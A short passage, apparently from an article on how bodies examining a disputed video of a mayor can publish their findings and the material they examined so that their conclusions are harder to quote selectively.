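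The bodies can make selective quotation harder by publishing their findings on one page, with the question, answer and evidence for each side by side. For the mayor video, the page might list that two seconds are missing before anyone speaks, that the remaining conversation shows no cuts, and that no court has yet considered whether he was serious.

When two bodies directly contradict each other on the same question, each should publish a list of the material it examined. If one laboratory examined the phone and the original file while the other had only the newspaper's copy, the first laboratory's finding deserves more weight, whatever the official status of either. A reporter can make that comparison in minutes, but a voter can't if they have seen only the mayor's post about the favourable report.
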